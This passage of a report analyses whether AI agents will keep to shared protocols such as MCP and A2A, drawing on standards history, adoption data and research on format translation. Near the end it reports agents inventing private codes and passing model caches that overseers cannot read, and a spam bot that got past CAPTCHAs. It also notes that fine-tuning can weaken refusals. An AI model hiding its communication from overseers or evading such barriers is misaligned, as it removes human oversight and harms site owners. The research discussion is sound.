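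In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for these contracts and two other practices. It found that the contracts had kept Amazon's version off other manufacturers' devices and protected Google's position in search. Google replied that it needed the contracts to prevent fragmentation, but the Commission saw no credible evidence that the alternative versions would have worked badly. An EU court upheld most of the decision in 2022 and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. After the Commission's decision, Google let manufacturers sell incompatible devices in Europe alongside ordinary ones and began charging a licence fee for its apps there.

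The contracts are evidence that Google thought some manufacturers would otherwise leave the common version. They don't show how many would have left, or whether customers would have been worse off. Their force also came from a network effect, since few manufacturers could do without an app store that nearly all Android developers used. Google could therefore make compatibility a condition of access to the store, and a gatekeeper could impose a conduct rule in the same way.

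### When a split is worth having

A common standard also has drawbacks, which can outweigh its benefits in the model. One example is the contested fork between the furniture maker, with c = 5, and the leading timber supplier, with c = −5, if the private benefit of each firm's own format rises from 2 to 6. If each keeps its own format, each gets 6, for a total of 12. If both use the maker's format, the maker gets 11 and the supplier loses 5, for a total of 6, so the firms do better overall with separate formats. But these totals leave out their customers, who may have wanted compatibility most, so a split that is efficient for the firms could still be bad for everyone else.

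Some splits sped up improvement. Browsers advanced quickly while Microsoft and Netscape competed, and Berkeley's programmers developed an operating system that AT&T had nearly abandoned. Other splits were less successful. From 1871, American promoters built hundreds of narrow-gauge railways, which could follow sharper curves through mountains and so needed fewer tunnels and bridges. This helped in Colorado, but many lines elsewhere relied on savings that never appeared, and enthusiasm collapsed after two companies failed in 1883 while trying to link Ohio and Texas.

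In slides on the same research, Simcoe and Watson suggest that a fork is more likely to be good when people want variety, when nobody yet knows which design is best, when the new version adds features without degrading its rivals, and when people can easily convert between versions or use several at once. Berkeley's early work on Unix added features without degrading rival versions, whereas Microsoft's changes to Java did degrade them. Several of the four conditions may hold for agents.

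### Where a split among agents might start

These cases are a selection that Simcoe and Watson call unrepresentative, plus the two Google cases. They suggest possible reasons for a split but can't show how often standards split.

The most serious breaks in communication came from large companies, which fits the model. The owner of a modified agent is usually like MSN Messenger in 1999, with much to gain from reaching users on other networks and little to gain from shutting them out. A large timber marketplace is more likely to cause a split. It could accept orders in the common format but add private fields for discounts and fast delivery that only its own agents could fill in.

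Splitting from a standard is easiest when a new version comes out. Modem makers split when speeds increased, and Google dropped federation when it replaced Google Talk. Everyone has to install new software then anyway, so moving to something incompatible takes little extra work. Agents are easy to update, so opportunities to split could be frequent.

Groups that deal mainly with one another can also end up with different standards without planning to exclude outsiders, as the railway regions did. The split caused problems for the railways only when they began to carry more freight between regions. A group of agents inside one company might use a private format for years and notice the problem only when it started buying from outsiders.

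Split standards usually reunited only when someone could get the parties to switch together. A standards body did this for modems, and a cartel did it for Southern railways. Neither had to enforce the common standard afterwards. A railway that had converted, for example, had no reason to move its rails back.

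## How far have AI agents adopted common protocols?

By December 2026, most large AI companies used MCP to connect agents to tools. A2A was the leading protocol for connecting agents to one another, but it had far fewer confirmed users. Companies were still proposing rival standards for finding agents and for making payments through them.

### One timber order, two protocols

Suppose the furniture maker's agent needs 200 oak boards by Friday. It starts by fetching the timber supplier's Agent Card, a file the supplier publishes at a standard address on its website. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts 14 fields in the current version of the card, eight of them compulsory. The fields include the agent's name, a plain-language description, a list of its skills and the web addresses where it accepts messages.

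The maker's agent finds a skill for reserving timber and sends a message asking for the boards. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, explains that the supplier's agent may then answer at once or open a task, a record of the job with its own identifier. The task passes through fixed states, such as "submitted" and "working", until it reaches a final one, such as "completed" or "rejected". The maker's agent can check the state at any time or give the supplier an address for updates.

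The supplier's agent now uses MCP to check the warehouse stock. It reaches the stock database through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. The agent's scaffold contains a matching program, the MCP client, which requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs, and the scaffold passes this list to the model. The model picks the stock-checking tool and writes the inputs "oak" and "200". The client sends the call, and the server runs the query and finds only 140 boards. The scaffold then adds this result to the text that the model reads next.

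The supplier's agent changes the task's state to "input required" and asks whether the maker will take 140 boards on Friday and the rest on Monday. The maker's agent agrees in a second message that carries the same task identifier. The supplier's agent then reserves the boards through another MCP call, marks the task "completed" and returns an order confirmation.

The supplier's agent could also have hired a haulier's agent through A2A. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar chain for a holiday, in which a travel agent passes the customer's name and dates to a hotel's agent that the customer has never heard of. Each agent sees only what the next one returns.

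With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), ten AI applications and twenty services need ten clients and twenty servers instead of up to 200 separate connectors. Connecting every mail service to internet mail reduces the number of connections in the same way.

### An earlier language for agents

Agents had a common language well before they were built on language models. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a group of companies and universities founded in 1996, designed the FIPA Agent Communication Language (FIPA ACL). Each message specified the kind of act it performed, such as "request", "propose" or "inform", along with its sender, receiver and vocabulary.

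FIPA defined these acts by the sender's state of mind. An agent could properly "inform" another that oak was in stock only if it believed this and wanted the other to believe it too. This made honesty, a rule of conduct, part of the definition of a message. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody could tell whether an agent complied, because nobody outside an agent can inspect its beliefs.

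FIPA ACL remained mostly a research language, for practical reasons. Two agents could understand each other only if they shared a formal vocabulary, which somebody had to write for each industry. Few companies had agents that needed to communicate with unfamiliar ones, and those that wanted to connect their software could use ordinary web interfaces, which their programmers already understood. The language never gained enough users to benefit from network effects.

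MCP and A2A require less of their users. Both run over the ordinary web, and neither defines a message by what its sender believes. A language model can also read a tool's description without a formal vocabulary.

### How rival companies came to share MCP

David Soria Parra proposed MCP to Justin Spahr-Summers, a colleague at Anthropic, in the summer of 2024. Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). OpenAI had already tried to build its own platform, first with ChatGPT plugins and then with a store for customised chatbots. In March 2025 it added MCP to its developer tools, and Google announced support the following month. By December, products using MCP included ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025).

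These companies most likely adopted a competitor's standard because of an indirect network effect. Moure and colleagues counted well over 5,000 MCP servers in August 2025, and a company that added an MCP client to its product could use them without writing a connector for each. This made the gain from adopting MCP (c in Simcoe and Watson's terms) large. The company also gave up little (b), since an MCP client doesn't oblige it to open its own products to anyone.

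The companies still had reason to worry that Anthropic would change the protocol to suit itself. To address this, Anthropic gave up sole control in December 2025 by donating MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation. It set up the foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects. Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined as top-tier members. By February 2026 the foundation had 146 members, including Huawei (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

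A2A took a similar path. Google announced it on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partners and handed it to the Linux Foundation in June. IBM merged its work on a rival, the Agent Communication Protocol, into A2A that summer. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, and in August A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that more than 150 organizations back the protocol. Sharing a foundation makes A2A and MCP less likely to become competitors, though members can still support both without relying on either.

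### Downloads, directories and working servers

The most quoted figures for MCP are downloads of its software development kits, the ready-made code that programmers use to build clients and servers. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Downloads are a better measure of growth than of the number of users, because many companies' systems download a fresh copy every time they test or install a program. One busy team can account for thousands of downloads.

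Server directories are also a poor guide to adoption. On 5 December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140 servers but had download counts for only 24,806 of them. Ten servers accounted for about 65% of the measured installs. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) had earlier gathered more than 10,000 listings from several directories and classed 2,436 as invalid. Only 862 servers appeared in all three of the directories it compared.

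In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), researchers tried to contact 179 listed servers directly and reached 76 (42.5%). They reached 20 of 29 from the official registry and 56 of 150 from Smithery, a commercial directory. The Smithery sample deliberately included obscure servers along with popular ones, so the share of calls that fail is probably much lower than the share of servers that can't be reached.

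*Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of at least 21,000 MCP servers open to the internet in May 2026, and its own scans confirmed about 640. Of 464 servers that responded in one scan, 193 were unreachable about three days later. Many were probably short-lived experiments. Internet scans miss servers on users' own computers or inside company networks, so they can't count all MCP servers.

Counts of actual calls are better evidence that people use MCP. By August 2026, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). Without a starting figure, this could be growth from very little. But the email service Resend passed a million calls in a month. *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) reports that calls at Neon, a database company, had grown by about 14% a week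 since August, doubling roughly every five weeks. All these figures come from companies pleased with their results, and nobody collects figures from companies that tried MCP and stopped.

Models from rival developers use the same MCP server to connect to PostHog, which sells software for analysing how people use products. In one recent week shown on PostHog's *MCP leaderboard*, Anthropic's models made 64.8% of the calls to that server, OpenAI's 32.1% and xAI's 2.1%. Scaffolds that customers had written themselves accounted for 3.5%.

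That last figure is some of the only evidence about customised agents. It shows that people who write their own scaffolds use the common protocol, as the weak claim predicts. But PostHog's MCP server can record only agents that use MCP, so an agent whose owner had dropped the protocol and connected some other way would not appear in the data.

### Who uses A2A?

In November 2026, Rijo wrote in an explainer on the advertising news site PPC Land that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. The figure matches the audit by Kochar and colleagues, which Rijo had covered twelve days earlier in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* (2026).

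The 22 companies are the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies in a Forbes ranking, and xAI and DeepSeek, which Kochar and colleagues added because their chatbots are popular. In October 2026 the researchers read the companies' documentation and recorded which protocols each company used in its own products.

| | In the company's own products | Including partner platforms and outside software packages |
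|---|---|---|
| MCP | 16 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| A2A | 5 of 22 | 12 of 22 |

The count of 12 is generous because the evidence for Apple, Meta and Databricks was minimal. Four of the 22 companies had no AI agent or agent-building platform open to the general public. The researchers selected companies by size and popularity, so the sample provides little evidence about the banks, retailers and manufacturers that might use A2A to connect their own agents. The gap between the two protocols is still large, and both were measured in the same companies with the same method. Kochar and colleagues found that A2A was the only agent-to-agent protocol used by more than one company, so the main alternative to A2A is probably using no such protocol at all.

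Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains for A2A and collected 310 Agent Cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. At that rate, the furniture maker would be unlikely to find even one timber supplier with a public card. But a company can also send its card directly to its partners or keep it in a private registry, and an outside scan would miss those cards.

The cloud data company Eon uses A2A privately, between its own agents. Its engineers had built an assistant out of several specialised agents, and when three of these had to move to separate systems, they connected them through A2A instead of inventing a format for each. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the engineers complain that the protocol didn't carry the identity of the person asking or enough information for someone else to check an answer, but they would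 choose it again. Eon's case shows that A2A can be worth using without outside partners. It is weak evidence about network effects between companies, because Eon controlled both ends of the connection.

The cloud services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft support A2A, as do the business-software companies Salesforce and SAP. But if most of their customers' agents deal only with other agents inside the same company, A2A could be widely installed and still connect very few agents from different companies. That would leave the weak claim largely untested for A2A, because most of these agents would have no outside partners to lose.

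### When a new version breaks the old one

Version 1.0 of A2A made changes that look minor to a person but make it incompatible with version 0.3. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* lists these changes, which include renaming the command for sending a message from "message/send" to "SendMessage" and the task status "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". The card now gives an ordered list of addresses for the agent instead of just one. An older program that looks for the old names will fail even if the content of the messages is the same.

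The designers provided a way to run both versions. The kit for Python handles messages in either format, and a client can state which version it uses so that the server returns a clear error if it can't use that version. But the kit for JavaScript reached version 1.0 only on 22 July 2026, about four months after the specification was final. Until then, Python and JavaScript developers had different versions to build on.

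The change has confused even specialists. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, an undated online catalogue, found 421 providers with a card, judged that only 258 of the cards conformed to version 1.0, and concluded that the format is "fragmenting faster than it is spreading". But the catalogue treats a field called "supportedInterfaces" as an error, although version 1.0 requires it, and passes several cards that declare version 0.3. Some of the cards it fails may therefore be the most up to date. A clearer problem is that 36 providers still had their cards at an address that A2A dropped in July 2025 and that current clients don't check.

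MCP has also changed quickly, with five dated versions in its first two years. Before the July 2026 version, some servers had to keep a record of a client's earlier requests, so each new request had to go to the same machine, or the machines had to share their records. Now every request carries the information needed to process it, so any available machine can handle it. This gave companies with heavy traffic a strong reason to upgrade, but owners of small servers that already worked had very little reason to do so.

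Inertia keeps a modified agent compatible only as long as the protocol stays the same. New versions are frequent, so an owner who never updates the message code falls behind. Modified agents could be especially prone to this, because a firm that has customised its scaffold may have to redo its changes to install the developer's latest version. Such agents would stop following the common format without anyone intending it. Their owners would probably return to it once orders began to fail.

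### Finding, buying and advertising

A2A specifies what a card looks like but not how to find the cards of unfamiliar companies. Several groups want to supply a directory for this. In the summer of 2026, authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published Agentic Resource Discovery. Cisco had already started AGNTCY, which covers discovery and identity. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, points out that whoever controls how agents find services also influences which services they find. A timber supplier might lose orders because a directory listed it on the second page, even if its agent followed every protocol correctly.

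Branscombe quotes an analyst who calls the situation a "land grab". Three different protocols have been called ACP: one from IBM, one that connects coding agents to programmers' editors, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe.

Commerce protocols standardise how an agent shops, such as how it fills a basket and hands over payment. OpenAI and Stripe introduced theirs in September 2025, and Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with large retailers. OpenAI and Google each want people to shop through their own assistant, so each gains a lot from having its own standard. A shop that wants orders from both assistants may have to support both protocols. A large retailer can manage that, but a furniture maker with a small online shop may pick one or leave the choice to its shop software provider.

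Online advertising has split in a similar way. AAMP, from the trade body IAB Tech Lab, and the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) both let agents buy and sell advertising space. PPC Land reported that in August 2026 IAB Tech Lab's chief operating officer counted thirteen functions that both have, including price negotiation, human approval before an agent spends money, and communication through MCP and A2A. Agents on the two sides can therefore share the lower-level protocols but still lack a common way to describe a campaign or agree on a price.

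Jochen Schlosser, the chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform, estimates that connecting to the platforms that sell publishers' advertising space takes 250 to 350 days of work with custom connections, compared with 50 on a shared standard (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). This is one executive's estimate, but it suggests that a shared standard would have a large coordination benefit. The industry still had not agreed on one by September 2026, when neither of its two protocols was in use on a large scale. This looks like fragmentation, as with the modems of 1997.

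### Chinese protocols

Chinese companies have adopted MCP and developed alternatives to it. Alibaba's cloud service and Baidu added support for MCP in spring 2025, and Alipay released an MCP server that lets agents take payments. As a member of the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei has some say in how both main protocols develop.

The best-known alternative is the Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project started by developers in China. It is meant for agents that meet on the open internet without a central directory. Each agent has a verifiable identifier, and agents can negotiate a format before they start work. The protocol overlaps more with A2A than with MCP. It is unclear how much traffic it carries, and its published specification, like A2A's list of partners, is weak evidence of use.

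A regional split in protocols would resemble the split in railway gauges. A Chinese factory whose agents deal mostly with Chinese suppliers and payment services would lose little by using a domestic protocol for that trade, and it could keep A2A or a converter for its exports. A government could reinforce the split by requiring a domestic standard for public purchases, although the British and American experience with ODF and OSI suggests that this wouldn't determine which protocols companies use with one another. So far, MCP has spread between regions more easily than the agent-to-agent protocols, probably because a company can use it to connect its own agent to its own tools without waiting for a foreign partner to adopt it.

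### Private connectors and stored context

A shared protocol also doesn't prevent a company from giving its own agent better access than outside agents get. Google and Microsoft build Gemini and Copilot into their own office programs, and neither company needs an outside standard to reach its customers' documents. An outside agent can use MCP, but it gets only what the company chooses to expose.

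Moure and colleagues think the more important lock-in will come from stored context, meaning the conversations, files and preferences that an AI application accumulates about its user. They observe that models are becoming interchangeable, so companies need another way to keep customers. Stored context can keep them because each conversation helps the application give better answers, so the customer uses it more and adds more context. A customer who leaves loses all that context, even if the new application works with the same tools.

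After two years of use, the furniture maker's hosted assistant might have stored memories of which suppliers deliver late and how far each will lower its prices. MCP would let the firm connect a competing assistant to all its tools in an afternoon, but the new assistant would lack those memories. MCP could in principle transfer them, because an AI application can act as a server as well as a client. In August 2025, however, OpenAI gave developers no way to read a user's ChatGPT memories, even with the user's consent, and no standard specified what a memory server should offer.

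The services that hold a firm's data can also cut off access to it. Moure and colleagues report that Salesforce, which owns the messaging service Slack, restricted the search company Glean's access to Slack data while launching competing products. They propose requiring large platforms to open their data to applications that users have authorised, much as European law requires banks to do for payment companies. They also propose making AI memory portable.

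Their brief explains the companies' incentives well, but it doesn't measure how many customers stay because of stored context. A user can already ask one assistant to list what it remembers, then give the list to another. This keeps facts such as a supplier's usual delivery time, but it may lose patterns that the first assistant inferred and never stated.

The argument also applies unevenly to modified agents. A firm that runs its own open-weight model can store the agent's memory in its own scaffold and keep that memory when it changes models. But services can still shut out the firm's agent, and a private connector would then work only for the agents that the service's owner favours. Moure and colleagues note that Google came to dominate both email and web browsing even though both run on open protocols. Google's dominance is bad for competition, but people with other email providers can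 still write to Gmail users, so lock-in to a company needn't break a common format.

### Which layers have tipped

A good test of whether a market has tipped is what a newcomer with no existing ties would choose. A company that builds a new tool for agents in December 2026 would almost certainly offer an MCP server, because the major assistants can all use one. By this test, the market for connecting agents to tools has tipped to MCP. Agents can still work without a common tool protocol, by calling a service's ordinary web interface or running its command-line program, but no rival protocol has comparable support.

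A newcomer that wanted its agents to deal with other companies' agents would probably choose A2A, though it might first ask whether it needed a protocol at all. A2A leads a market that is still small. In the example with a thousand agents, a common format was worth joining only after about 200 others had joined, and A2A may well not have reached that point in most industries. A large customer such as a supermarket chain could quickly change this by requiring its suppliers to use A2A, but it could just as easily require something else.

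For discovery, commerce and advertising, the newcomer would have to guess which standard to use or support several. This pattern fits Simcoe and Watson's model. Nobody makes much money from the name of the field that holds a tool's inputs, so the private benefit of a different format is small. But a company can make a lot from deciding which seller an agent finds first and whose payment system it uses. MCP and A2A may even make it easier for those layers to split into competing standards, because a company can build a new commerce protocol on top of them without designing the rest.

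## Could agents that translate do without a common protocol?

The weak claim assumes that an agent with a private format loses its partners. A language model may prevent that loss, because it can read an unfamiliar format and write a converter for it on demand. The network effect that keeps agents on MCP or A2A could then be much weaker than the one that kept office workers on Word.

### Connecting without the platform's consent

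Samuele Marro and Philip Torr argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that agents that translate between systems could do without a common protocol. Companies used to pay programmers to write and maintain a converter for each pair of systems, and many connections weren't worth the expense. A model can now read two specifications, work out which fields correspond and write the converter. If there is no specification, it can click buttons and fill in forms on a website as a person would. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, agents' success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%.

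An agent's ability to use websites matters most when the other side wants to stay incompatible. AOL could shut out Microsoft by changing its private protocol overnight. A timber marketplace can hide its ordering system from outside agents, but it still has to show human buyers a web page, and the furniture maker's agent can order through that page with the firm's account. Marro and Torr conclude that closing a platform will bring its owner little benefit.

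Platforms have some defences against automated access. Many forbid it in their terms of service, though it is unclear how far courts will enforce those terms. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, sends suspected AI crawlers into a maze of nonsense pages. Lock-in could also shift to the companies that run agents, since a company whose agents bring a shop most of its orders can dictate terms to the shop.

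The same ability also helps agents that behave badly. Marro and Torr cite Akirabot, a program that got past CAPTCHAs and spammed more than 80,000 websites with messages written by an OpenAI model. An agent that can get around barriers to competition can probably also get around barriers that enforce rules of conduct.

Marro and Torr still want common protocols. They call for open standards that let agents find each other and delegate tasks, and for converters between A2A, MCP and any later protocols in case the standards split.

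### Agora, where agents write their own formats

Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, had already built Agora, a system in which agents make up formats as they need them. Two agents start in plain language. If they keep exchanging the same kind of message, they negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of a stricter format. Each agent's model can then write a short program to handle such messages, which avoids paying to run a model every time.

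A message in an agreed format carries a hash of the protocol document (a code computed from its exact text) and at least one address where the receiver can download the document. A receiver without a program for the format can have its model read the document and reply. If a program fails, the agents go back to plain language.

In one demonstration, an agent that managed bookings for London tours asked another for weather forecasts. Negotiating a format and writing the programs cost $0.043, while an average exchange in plain language cost $0.020, so the format paid for itself by the third query. In a network of 100 agents that booked hotels, called taxis and ordered food, 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 in plain language.

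The comparison is with plain language, not with a protocol that every agent already supports without negotiation. It gives translating agents a reason to want fixed formats for frequent messages, but not a reason to do without standards. Network effects also reappeared inside Agora. The agents shared their protocol documents through three databases, and the network gradually settled on common formats for particular tasks without any central authority. Every agent also had to support Agora's own wrapper, a message with three fields sent over the ordinary web, so Agora still needed a compulsory standard, though a much smaller one.

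Agora has not become a leading protocol. In the audit of 22 large AI companies, A2A was the only agent-to-agent protocol that more than one company used. However, *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer for negotiating formats in the Agent Network Protocol. Standards work also continues. In slides from the Internet Engineering Task Force's July meeting in Vienna (IETF, 2026), speakers from China Mobile, Huawei and Nokia list use cases for agent protocols and look for gaps in the existing ones.

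### A lone agent with a translator

In the example with 1,000 agents, a lone agent benefits from leaving the common format if translation recovers 90% of the value it would otherwise lose. It gives up only about 1 of the common format's 9.99 and gains 2 from a private format. If translation takes no resources to run, the agent breaks even at a recovery rate of about 80%.

The effect of translation on the common format depends on who translates. If an agent that has left the common format converts its own messages before sending them, its partners still receive the common format. This takes a single converter, and the common format survives as the one everybody translates into, as internet mail did for the email gateways. The weak claim also survives, because outsiders can still read what the agent sends. But if the receivers translate, the agent can send messages in any format, and the common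 format no longer constrains it.

Even when each agent translates for itself, all of them can end up worse off. Suppose each conversion preserves 85% of a connection's value. The first agent to leave the common format loses about 1.5 and gains 2. Once every agent has left, each message is converted into the common format and then out of it, which preserves 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, of the value. Each agent then gets 7.2 from its partners and 2 from its private format, for a total of 9.2. That is less than the 9.99 each started with, but an agent that returned alone would give up 2 to regain about 1.3.

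This has the same structure as the littering problem. If translation is easy but slightly lossy, agents could abandon a shared format that all of them would rather have kept. With 90% recovery, they would come out slightly ahead, at about 10.1.

### How good are the translations?

In *SAGAI-MID*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) gave six models ten conversion tasks, such as turning a weather report into a newer format with different field names, units and structure. The models either translated each message themselves or wrote a converter. Converters produced exactly the right output 83% of the time on average, compared with 77% for direct translation, and the best model reached 90% with a converter. The models nearly always found the right fields but sometimes put wrong values in them. They got the two hardest tasks, one of which involved converting temperatures, right only about half the time.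 The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

A new translation took between 9 and 104 seconds on average, depending on the model. Once the system had saved a converter, each further message took less than a millisecond. Time and cost are therefore a minor obstacle between regular partners, such as the furniture maker and its forty suppliers, but a bigger one for an agent that deals with a new partner every minute.

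A converter that gets 90% of messages right can still lose more than 10% of a connection's value. If it turns an order for 200 boards into one for 200 cubic metres, the loss could wipe out the profit on many correct orders, and if the converter is saved and reused, it will repeat the mistake every time.

Ordinary tests may not catch such a mistake. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied repairs to programs after 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. Some of these changes cause no error message; a priority level may come out as "3" instead of its name, for example. Checks on typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs, but adding one input, written from the release notes to test the change, cut this to 6.5%.

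Those percentages cover every wrong repair that could be assembled from a fixed set of code pieces, so they don't show how often models make mistakes. Chen and colleagues also had three models write whole programs. The strongest made few mistakes, but its mistakes were harder to catch. Of its wrong programs that ran without an error, 71% passed the typical checks and 48% still passed with the extra input.

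Models also work better with some formats than with others. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tested eleven models on up to 32 equivalent ways of describing the same tools and found large differences in performance. Training improved a model's results on a format only if it had included that kind of format change. A popular protocol may therefore have an advantage even among agents that can translate, because models are more likely to have seen it in training.

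### Receivers that forgive errors

In an early specification of the Internet Protocol, Jon Postel advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. This helped the early internet work despite vague specifications and faulty programs. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023; RFC 9413) warns that too much tolerance damages a protocol over time. When receivers accept a faulty message, the sender gets no sign of the fault. Other programs start to depend on the fault, and new ones must accept it too in order to connect, so it eventually becomes part of the standard in practice, even if it contradicts the specification.

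One example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The specification let a program list its optional features in any order, but some widely used servers dropped the connection if the last item was empty. Other programs had to end their lists with a non-empty item to work with these faulty servers.

Thomson and Schinazi see two stable states. When most receivers are strict, a newcomer's faulty program fails and its developer fixes it. Faulty programs work when most receivers are permissive, and newcomers have to be permissive too. They recommend strictness with clear error messages, which they call "virtuous intolerance", as long as people can update their software and keep the specification current.

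A language model can understand messages that don't follow the protocol exactly. If the protocol requires "quantity" and an order says "qty", the model reads it correctly and fills an order that a conventional program would reject. This flexibility causes problems when two models interpret the same message differently. For example, one supplier's model might take "200" to mean boards, while another's takes it to mean metres.

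Experimental evidence suggests that models respond to error messages much more reliably than to bad content. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, interfered with the tools of six models, none among the strongest now available. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Telling them to check each result made no difference.

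Messages between agents raise the same difficulty. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, introduced faults into the messages of small teams of agents. Among tasks that failed after part of a message's content went missing, 76.2% failed without immediate warning. In one case, an agent assigned to verify evidence accepted a message that lacked three required fields.

An owner can combine a model that tolerates variations in format with a strict program that checks each message first. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026), Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy tested this with a small open-weight model after renaming fields and adding similar-looking tools. When a strict checker gave the model the exact error in a call, accuracy on one set of tasks rose from 58% to 80.5%. Retrying without that feedback had little effect. The repairs used 33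 to 47% more tokens, the units of text that models process, and added about 3.5 seconds per task on average.

Agents can reject messages that don't follow the common format, but their owners may not want them to. A supplier that rejects a badly formed order may lose it to a competitor whose model accepts it. If most suppliers accept such orders for this reason, a modified agent that drifts from the common format will face no pressure to return to it, and it can drift a long way without anyone having decided to abandon the format.

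### Private shorthand and internal states

Agents that work together often have a reason to shorten their messages, since model providers charge by the amount of text. *GlossoGen* (2026) put language-model agents in an emergency-response scenario where they held different information and had little time. Over repeated rounds, the agents developed new language. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models to invent vocabularies for describing images. Some of these vocabularies were more efficient than ordinary language and hard for outside observers to interpret. Both experiments encouraged new language, through time pressure or direct instructions, so they show that agents can develop a private code but not how often agents do so in real work.

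Other researchers have had models communicate without words. A model normally turns its internal numbers into text, which the receiving model turns back into numbers. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, surveys systems that send the numbers directly. One method sends the key-value cache, the stored results of a model's calculations on everything it has read so far. *KVMARK* (2026) reports that this improves accuracy on mathematics, common-sense and programming tests without further training. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) tests whether such gains come from the message itself or from receiving any cache at all, by giving the receiver a cache from the wrong example.

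Compatibility matters more for exchanging caches than for exchanging text, because the simplest systems work only if the agents share one model architecture. A fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model usually keeps its architecture, so its cache would still be in a format the original model accepts, though the changed weights might make the contents harder to use. Liu lists communication across architectures as an open problem. For now, a company that runs many copies of one model can exchange caches internally, but it still needs text or a common protocol to place an order with a supplier.

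This is consistent with the weak claim, since the group keeps the common format for outsiders. Human oversight is harder to preserve. A manager can read a log of plain-language messages or Agora's protocol documents, but not a cache, which is a very large set of numbers. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), which studies malicious agents that share such caches, mentions hybrid designs that keep some text to give people more control. The text would help only if it matched what the numbers conveyed, and a manager has no easy way to check that. Keeping messages readable is therefore a conduct rule, and an agent that breaks it saves money without losing any of the partners that share its code.

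### What a converter can't supply

A supplier needs some things from an order that a model can't work out from another format. Zou and colleagues argue that current agent protocols specify how to exchange messages but not how an agent proves who runs it or what it has authority to do. They propose signed credentials for this. A converter can move a credential from one message to another, but it can't create a valid one without the issuer's secret key.

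Translation can even invalidate a digital signature, because the signature covers the exact text of a message. A converter that renames one field breaks it, just as a mailing list's footer can break a DKIM signature. The furniture maker would have to sign the order again after conversion, or sign it in the supplier's format from the start. Either way, the two firms need to agree on what makes a signature valid.

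Permission and legal commitment raise the same problem. If the supplier's format has a field for a manager's approval and the maker's private format doesn't, the converter has to stop, leave the field empty or make up a value. As a last resort, Larsen and Moghaddam's system falls back on fixed rules that always produce some output, which is sensible for a weather report but dangerous for an approval. Even a perfectly translated order doesn't bind the furniture maker to pay unless someone with the authority to commit the firm has agreed to it.

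## What does fine-tuning change in an agent?

Fine-tuning changes an agent's model, but whether the agent follows a protocol depends mostly on its scaffold. An owner can therefore change what an agent is willing to do without changing the format of its messages. In experiments, fine-tuned models have usually kept their ability to call tools or regained it with little effort, but training on even harmless data has often made them less likely to refuse harmful requests.

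### Where the protocol is handled

In the timber order traced earlier, the model wrote only the name of a tool and its inputs, and ordinary code handled the rest of the MCP call.

Models from different families write tool calls differently. NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo software shows that Llama 4 writes a list in the style of the Python programming language, while many Qwen models write JSON, a common format of named fields, between a pair of tags. Programs that run models have a parser for each format, which finds the call in the model's text and converts it into a standard structure, so the timber supplier never sees the model's own format. vLLM's *Tool Calling* explains that the operator of vLLM, one such program, chooses a parser and a matching template for the model's input when starting the server. Red Hat's *Tool call parser type reference* describes a similar choice for its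 own server.

The wrong parser can do more damage than a change to the weights. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) paired Qwen2.5-Coder models with the parser that vLLM's documentation lists for Qwen2.5, and the software recognised none of their tool calls. With a matching parser and template, the score was 196 out of 200 on a standard test. Some mismatches produce no error message, so the scaffold can't distinguish them from cases where the model didn't try to call a tool.

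Scaffolds can also tolerate variation. The scaffold in *PDE-Agents* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, tries four ways of parsing a tool call, the last of which repairs truncated JSON.

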